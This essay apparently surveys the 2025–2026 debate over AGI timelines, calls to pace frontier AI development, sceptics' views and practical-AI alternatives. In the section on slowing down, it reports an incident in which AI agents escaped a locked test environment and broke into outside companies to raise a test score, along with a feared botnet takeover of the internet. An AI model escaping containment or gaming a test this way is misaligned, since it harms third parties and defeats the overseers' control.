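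The step could therefore fail because research taste doesn't improve with more training, or because something else holds up the work. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* argues that computing power is the real limit and suggests that the warning may be marketing. Favaro and Clark accept that progress could stall for lack of chips, electricity or a new idea, but think this is unlikely because none of the abilities they measure has begun to level off. They think Anthropic is probably heading for a future where AI does much of the research and people still choose the directions. Such an AI would be less autonomous than the researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028.

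AGI could still arrive if this step failed, only later. If scaling itself stopped working, the whole argument would fail.

### From general research to practical benefits

Anthropic expects an AI that can do AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. This is the main reason to think the direct route to AGI is also the shortest route to useful results. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which few people expect from small improvements to chatbots.

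Favaro and Clark are more cautious about how soon people would notice AGI's benefits. They write that an AI cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use just by being more intelligent. Even if it found the right molecule in a week, patients would still wait years for trials. This weakens the promise that AGI would bring most of its benefits soon after it arrives. It isn't a reason to choose a narrower system built only to find drugs, though, because those drugs would need the same trials.

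### Why people with short timelines want to slow down

Even if AGI is near, the case for building it as fast as possible depends on showing that delay would do more harm than good. Amodei accepts that AGI is near but rejects going as fast as possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that he believed AI had already begun to improve itself. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and that people might become unable to understand or control the results. The second was an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more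 capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He didn't say how likely this was.

He thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down therefore depends on AGI being fairly close, since there would be less to study and much less hurry if it were thirty years away.

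Slowing down also has a downside, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing down means a drug is discovered a year later, patients probably get it a year later too, however long the trials take. He has to believe that the extra safety justifies such delays.

### What the calls for pacing asked for

The requests became more demanding during 2026. In June, Anthropic wanted the world only to have the option of slowing or pausing. It expected to do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Scientific American noted that the request came from one of the fastest-moving companies. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. That same month, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government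 should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei asked for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous systems.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the employees weren't asking for one yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder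 of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the letter but said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Less than seven weeks later, Altman described pacing as a present need. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

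The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this straight away, with desks, badges and laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.
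- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The US government might have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In the meantime Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, so that it cannot overtake American companies while they slow down.

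Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team, wrote in his newsletter that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped between stopping, which would let less careful people take over, and continuing, which could do enormous harm.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, not just before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and the government could block it. The law would also require embedded evaluators and make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further. His new idea was a speed limit, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,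 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

Anthropic has started on a milder version. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The company has moved some staff to safety work and plans to move 100 more, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

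These delays matter to a company in a race, but they are small compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Each wait adds at most 14 days, so Anthropic would have to train 26 models to gain a year. With a 90-day wait, it would need about four.

### Who objected

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts they would have much force. He thinks a company could easily game its own risk report, and that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. He also says Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it could not.

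thezvi wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. In Part 2 Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That is a good objection to an American pause, but it has no force against one that China also observes. It also sits awkwardly with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did.

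Other critics accepted the need for limits but did not trust Amodei to design them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to an industry policing itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The call for legislation in Part 2 partly answers him. It does not answer the claim, made in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) on the conservative site Hot Air, that the outside auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Lawmakers could deal with much of that by barring auditors who have taken money from an AI company.

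People who agree that AGI is near, or already here, still disagree about how to handle it. Fortune's interview *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) mentions that Jensen Huang had described OpenAI's Astra as AGI. Yet Parekh's *AI* (2026) describes Huang and Amodei as opponents all year on China and open-source AI, and Amodei's plan depends on keeping chips from China. Altman said in the Fortune interview that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible case that the model is safe.

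The most powerful opponent of pacing is President Trump, who also rejects binding regulation of AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. But overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After winning the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted for a pacing law, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

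## The case that AGI still needs ideas nobody has

People who argue that AGI will arrive soon assume that developers already have roughly the right method and need more of it. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz that this was settled. Several prominent researchers disagree. They think today's models lack some ability that people have, and that more computing power and more of the same training won't supply it. They differ on which ability is missing, and not all of them think AGI is far away.

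In the AAAI survey of March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents shared their doubt, calling scaling up current approaches "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to Taylor Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. But the question was about a method, not a date, so someone who expected a new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2029 would have given the same answer as someone who expected neither this century.

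The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. The first well-known reasoning model was only six months old when the survey came out, so some respondents may have been thinking only of bigger models trained on more text. The 475 respondents chose to reply, so they weren't a random sample of the field, and they answered before coding agents became widely useful. Voss links their doubts to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data, but the best-known sceptics mostly give other reasons.

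### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. Karpathy answered that an agent should be like an intern or employee, and that nobody would hire the existing ones because they couldn't use a computer well enough or remember what their employer had told them.

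The memory problem comes from how an LLM stores information. Training leaves a compressed trace of the text in the model's adjustable values, which Karpathy compares to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. The model also has a context window, the text it can use at a given moment, which works more like a person's working memory. Patel estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, but about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much, for each token in its context window.

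An agent can therefore follow today's instructions and start tomorrow's session retaining nothing from them. Karpathy suspects that people move the day's lessons into long-term memory while they sleep, and LLMs have no equivalent step. He would like a model to review what happened, make practice material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of parameters for each user. Patel suggested that this ability might not need a new idea if developers rewarded a model for remembering things across many sessions. Karpathy doubted it, because the model would still start each session from the same place.

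Karpathy also thinks that models know too much. He wants researchers to strip out much of the memorised knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. He had just written nanochat, a small copy of ChatGPT's whole training process in about 8,000 lines of code, and found agents of little use for it. He had replaced a standard component that keeps several chips in step with one of his own, and the agents kept trying to put the standard one back. This matters for the idea that AI will soon do AI research, since new research often needs code that nobody has written before. Karpathy said this was why his timelines were longer.

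Karpathy's ten-year estimate was based on intuition. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail, he said "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported that he later described himself as five to ten times more pessimistic than people in San Francisco's AI circles, which is roughly the difference between expecting AGI in ten years and expecting it in one or two.

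Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, rejects more of the current method. According to Fortune, he called LLMs a "dead end". He objects that learning to predict what a person would write doesn't teach an LLM what will happen when it acts. He wants an agent that acts, sees the result and keeps adjusting for as long as it runs. Supporters of scaling like to quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton can point out that an LLM's training text is a huge store of human knowledge.

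Patel put Sutton's case to Karpathy by pointing out that an animal makes sense of the world without labels or a textbook. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, so evolution must have built in much of what it needs. Developers can't rerun evolution, and he regards training on internet text as a "crappy" but workable substitute. Patel objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so he thought evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning. If so, Sutton is right to look for one, though nobody yet knows how to build it.

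OpenAI's early history is evidence against training agents from scratch. Karpathy worked there on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of an LLM, which has already learned what a web page is.

Karpathy is critical of reinforcement learning too, even though current models depend on it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Simple reinforcement learning makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work gets a single mark at the end. A person would go back over the solution and work out which parts had helped. Karpathy still thinks reinforcement learning is better than the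 plain imitation that came before it.

### Learning more from less

Ilya Sutskever's main complaint is that models apply what they have learned far less broadly than people do. Patel interviewed him for *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, when Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they mostly scaled up one. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers", because training text is finite and he didn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

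Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. He described a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. He suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning exercises with public tests in mind, so models get a lot of practice at similar tasks.

Sutskever compared this to two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are an extreme version of the first.

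One objection is that people have had practice too, through millions of years of evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He credits Yann LeCun with the observation that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but notes that he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, yet people still learn them from far less material than models need. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. His argument is persuasive, though less so if mathematics mostly reuses older abilities, such as keeping track of objects in space.

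Sutskever mentions one possible improvement, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model with a good value function could drop an unpromising proof after 1,000 steps and learn from the mistake immediately. But he says a value function only makes training more efficient, and developers could get the same results without one. He has ideas about the deeper problem but says circumstances make it hard to discuss them, so outsiders can't judge the most important part of his case. He also says brain cells may do more computing than people think, which would make the problem harder.

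Sutskever wants to build something different from the AGI in OpenAI's charter. He says a human being isn't an AGI, because any one person lacks most skills and has to learn them. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn thousands of jobs at once and combine what they had learned, which no group of people can do. It might become superintelligent without doing AI research. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He thought current methods would keep improving, earn companies enormous revenue and then "peter out".

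François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, reached a similar view earlier. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this standard, a chess program that has played a million games has shown skill but not much intelligence. His original test gives a system a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wants to combine neural networks with program search, in which a system looks for a short program that fits the examples. The network would suggest which programs to try first.

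Chollet argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on LLMs had set AGI back by five to ten years, as Voss reports. Sutskever likewise complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. If they are right, the ideas may be missing partly because few people were looking for them. The search needn't take much computing power at first. Sutskever noted that AlexNet, the image recognition network that started the boom in neural networks, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all LLMs, never needed more than 64. Patel replied that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, so a small laboratory might be unable to tell that it had a good idea.

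### Understanding the world and inventing things

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about how the world behaves. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed building systems around a world model, which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action in the present situation. The model would predict only in outline, because it is useful to know that a cup falling off a table will break but pointless to predict where every piece will land. The system could use the model to compare several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems.

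How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that can't predict a falling cup might still do most work at a computer, but it couldn't do everything a person can. Brockman partly concedes this by treating robotics as an exception to his bet on text models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, which a program can apply the same way every time. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, published in June 2026, he predicted that there would be no AGI this decade and said we were "not even close". Marcus shares Demis Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI. At Davos that January, Hassabis had included physical skill and the ability to create a new genre of art in that definition, and said that today's systems were nowhere near that level. Marcus contrasted these remarks with the shorter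 timeline Hassabis gave at Stanford a few months later.

This shows that Hassabis had moved his date, but not which date was wrong. Marcus's argument in the post is mainly Hassabis's own list of missing abilities. The list would support a late date only if there were reason to think those abilities will take a long time to develop.

### Errors in long tasks

Reliability is the easiest of these objections to put into numbers. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is

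0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. At 90% per step, which would look impressive in a short demonstration, it falls to about one in 38,000. LeCun has made the same argument about how LLMs write. If every token has a small chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

Karpathy calls the work of improving reliability a "march of nines", because going from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. He had a perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In his five years at Tesla after that, his team gained perhaps two or three nines, and he still didn't consider the problem solved in 2025. He thinks important software is similar, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

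The march of nines is less discouraging for long tasks than it sounds. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance of completing 1,000. Each added nine therefore makes feasible tasks about ten times longer. If each nine takes the same amount of work, steady effort would make the length of feasible tasks grow exponentially.

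The calculation also assumes that the agent can't repair a mistake. If it gets a step right with probability *p*, and notices and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n.

An agent that is 99% reliable per step and catches half its errors completes the 100-step task about 61% of the time. If it catches nine in ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that is 99.9% reliable and catches none. Patel observed in 2025 that models seem most intelligent when they notice a wrong approach and go back. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives a later example from Karpathy himself. An agent spent 30 minutes building a video analysis dashboard, solving problems on its own. He said the work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

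An agent can notice a crash much more easily than it can notice that a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. If the agent misunderstood the request at the start, it will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. Errors of this kind aren't independent, so the formula underestimates the risk they pose.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that nobody may be able to correct the errors that build up if AI systems train their own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his example of a method for keeping the systems' behaviour in line with what people intend. If the method were 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. By then the systems used to catch the errors might have inherited them.

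### Who has changed position

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within weeks of the interview. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In March, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

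In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage that gives a model its core knowledge (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Alberto (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, describes the job as preparing Claude to improve itself. Seven months earlier, Karpathy had doubted that AI would soon be able to improve itself, partly because agents were weak at writing original code.

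By October 2026 he was saying that advanced AI could do in weeks work that might have taken some of the industry's most experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he thought only a small group was seeing this, while most professionals still got "only a modest uplift". In these statements he withdraws his claim that agents don't work, at least for coding, but he doesn't give a new date for AGI or show that agents can learn a job over several months. In January he was still warning that models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they might write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do.

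Sutskever seems to have kept his position and found more money to test it. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI, which the two companies said would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The Insider's Russian-language report *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that SSI studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Wanting more chips is consistent with his view of scaling, since new ideas also need testing at a large scale. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an unconfirmed rumour that SSI's first model would update its own values as it reads. That would be a direct attempt at the continual learning that he and Karpathy both find missing.

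Progress during 2026 makes it harder to argue that current methods are about to stall. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own forecasts from March 2025. He had expected four sources of progress to last through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computing power while a model answers, and better software around agents. All four were still working in October 2026, and models could do more than he had predicted. This counts against anyone who expected a plateau by now, but less against Sutskever, who expected current methods to go some distance before stalling and didn't say how far.

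AGI could arrive soon even if it still needs a new idea. Hassabis agrees that AI lacks continual learning, yet Tom's Guide reports that he has moved his AGI date earlier. Clark accepts that AI has not yet come up with anything as important as the transformer. He still sees about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human help, because he thinks most AI research is ordinary engineering. Sutskever thinks the field already knows how to do that engineering, and that it would lead to AGI only if the AI also found out how people learn so much from so little.

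## The case for putting practical uses first

All of these disagreements are about when AGI will arrive and how to build it. Other people care more about what companies and researchers do with AI in the meantime. They often call for "practical AI", but the phrase covers four separate proposals, and someone can support one without the others. In a hospital, they might look like this:

- Spread existing general models: the hospital buys a chatbot and reorganises its paperwork around it.
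- Build specialised systems: a developer makes a system that only reads scans.
- Keep AI as a tool: a model can suggest a dose, but a doctor makes the decision, even if the model could run the ward alone.
- Drop AGI as the goal of research: researchers try to reduce deaths from sepsis, for example, and choose their methods for that purpose.

A company can sell chatbots and software that reads medical scans while it tries to build AGI. But building the "highly autonomous systems" described in OpenAI's charter is incompatible with keeping AI as a tool. A company could instead build equally capable systems that leave a person in charge.

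### Spreading the models that exist

Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu made the best-known case for spreading the use of existing models in their August 2025 New York Times op-ed, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* They began by saying that it was uncertain when AGI would arrive. They thought Silicon Valley was so focused on AGI that it was alienating the public and missing chances to use the technology it already had. They also worried about falling behind China, which they saw as more interested in applications. They expected people who benefited from AI to become more enthusiastic about it. They described AGI as a gradual process with no endpoint.

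The argument holds even on Schmidt's short timeline. A month before the op-ed, he discussed how electricity supply might limit superintelligence, as Smith (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*. Even if AGI arrived in 2028, a clinic that started using AI in 2025 would already have had three years of benefit.

When AGI arrives affects how much preparation makes sense. If a clinic spent two years rebuilding its booking system around one model, and a newer model could then do the whole job without the rebuild, the clinic would have done better to wait. But some of the work would still be useful, such as digitising old records or settling who is liable for a mistake. Schmidt and Xu's argument is therefore strongest for changes that any later model would also require.

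Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, was blunter. He and David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, called AGI "overhyped", Goldman reports. Ng expected people to remain better than AI at many things for a long time, so he thought they should learn to build things with it. Unlike Schmidt and Xu's argument, this one depends on AGI being fairly distant. If AI could soon do everything a skilled person can, knowing how to direct it might not stay useful for long. Calling AGI "overhyped" doesn't necessarily mean expecting it to be distant, since someone could think that it will arrive in 2030 and that companies exaggerate what it will change.

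Satya Nadella's test, whether the world economy is growing at about 10% a year, is another reason to put uses first. A company can choose a benchmark that suits its model, but it has no such control over world economic growth. At 10% a year, the economy would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The drawback is that growth might lag improvements in the models by years. That may be fine for an investor who wants to know whether AI is paying off, but a government can't wait for economic growth to find out whether a model is dangerous.

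### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have the most detailed explanation of why the economic effects might come late. They published it in April 2025 as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and Schmidt and Xu discussed it in their op-ed. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They divide what people loosely call AI progress into four parts:

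- *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- *Adoption* is a decision by a person or organisation to use a product.
- *Diffusion* is the wider process through which use spreads and society adapts to it.

Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to reason, and use rose dramatically. Despite the disappointment over GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a success because OpenAI had got people to use a capability that already existed.

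They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, mostly because of what happened with electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and kept everything else the same, which brought little improvement. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the production line, which also required new ways of training, hiring and organising workers. The benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

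Turning a method into an application can also be slow. By playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Losing a million chess games hurts no one, but developers had to know that each version of a car was reasonably safe before they put many more on the road.

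Other kinds of work have their own delays. Much of what employees know is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that new scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies. They argue that societies shouldn't let AI developers run as many of these experiments as they like.

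If the later stages take most of the time, faster invention makes little difference. Suppose a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, two to turn into products, five for its first users to learn to use well, and twenty for everyone else to reorganise around. Even if an AI could do the inventing overnight, the whole process would still take 27 years instead of 29. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor told readers in September 2025 that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them. Their slow timeline never assumed that models would stop improving.

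The obvious objection is that more capable AI could shorten the other stages too. If it made each of them twice as fast, the remaining 27 years would become 13.5. Unlike an electric motor, an AI as capable as a person could help to plan a reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. It could also work for a new company with no old habits to change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Even if a firm took years to build a chatbot into its work, we couldn't infer much about how quickly it would adopt a system that could do a whole job by itself.

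Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits are outside the AI. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain, and a more capable program wouldn't get the reform approved. This answer is good for hospitals and airports but weaker for a software start-up, which can use a new agent the same afternoon without asking a regulator. They expect industries to change at different speeds, so the question is how much of the economy resembles a software start-up.

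People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. About 40% of American adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% adopted personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and because it ignores how many hours people spend using each. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by use.

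*Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter essay, asks whether anyone can develop AGI in an "ivory tower". If models can learn certain skills only through use in real workplaces, slow adoption would delay AGI itself as well as its effects. Greg Brockman seems to agree at least partly, since his reason for building office products was that OpenAI needed to learn from how people use them.

### What changed in 2026

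Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their claim since the original essay. In April 2025 they wrote that their argument applied even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". In September they still thought that self-improving AI wouldn't lead to superintelligence, but acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement.

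That is a significant exception, because Dario Amodei and others who expect AGI soon think such a break has already begun. Narayanan still holds that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that the slowest stage, in which whole industries reorganise, had not really started even in software engineering, which adopted coding agents early. He imagines that teams might have software made just for them, so fewer people would need to buy it from software companies. He doubts that AI companies can bring about this kind of change alone, just as it wasn't the electric utility's job to rearrange factories. Schmidt and Xu's appeal to Silicon Valley therefore reaches only some of the people who would have to act.

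In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL will study what holds back AI's effects on society and measure progress towards self-improvement. They say they now take the possibility of self-improvement seriously and expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models because the result may soon change.

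Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Someone who hears that AI will cure most diseases may reply that clinical trials take years. They agree, but they also ask how to make trials faster, for instance by running more of the tests in computer simulations. This makes their proposal more attractive, but it also makes their forecast less certain, because if governments can speed up trials and other procedures, the change that took decades with electricity might take less time with AI.

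Much of the criticism Narayanan and Kapoor receive is about the word "normal". Mounk, interviewing Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, remarked that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". Narayanan and Kapoor have said they would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology", but they didn't think this would show that they were offering an alternative to the idea of superintelligence. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on AI in education, rejects the label as a critic of AI rather than as someone who expects superintelligence. Neither objection is evidence about how fast AI will spread.

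### Building specialised systems

Daniel Saks, who runs the AI agent company Landbase, told Goldman that the future lay in "decentralized, domain-specific models" that outperform people in particular fields. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the digital health company Lirio, said that people who promote AGI draw resources away from concrete applications that could help society soonest. Both men work for companies that sell AI for particular uses, so they would benefit if customers and investors agreed with them.

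Mustafa Suleyman has proposed a more ambitious version of practical AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he said that Microsoft wanted to build AI that far exceeds people at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, without giving it unlimited scope or a high degree of autonomy.

A "specialised system" can mean a model trained for one job or an application built on a general model, and the two have very different implications for AGI research. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" in computing, where each step up reduces the effort programmers need to make a computer do something new. Large language models, for instance, made it fairly easy to build a translation app. But social media recommendation systems, which also use general machine learning methods, still need on the order of a million lines of other code.

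Software that reads hospital scans might use a general model and still require years of work on patient records, safety checks and approvals. Its developers would benefit from AGI research even though their product is specialised. They would compete with that research only if they needed the same chips, money or people to train their own model.

Training a specialised model makes more sense if AGI is far off. If the model takes three years to build and approve, the work is mostly wasted if a general model overtakes it after two, but patients get twelve years of use from it if that takes fifteen. Some buyers might prefer a specialised model whenever AGI arrives, because it has fewer functions to test and fewer ways to do harm. For example, a program that can only read scans can't send an email or delete a patient's records.

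### Keeping AI under human direction

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should keep AI as a tool and will still be able to as it improves. They care less about a system's intelligence than about its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. So Narayanan and Kapoor think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

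This wouldn't work in chess, where a player with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. When part of a job requires superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate that part and leave people in control of the rest.

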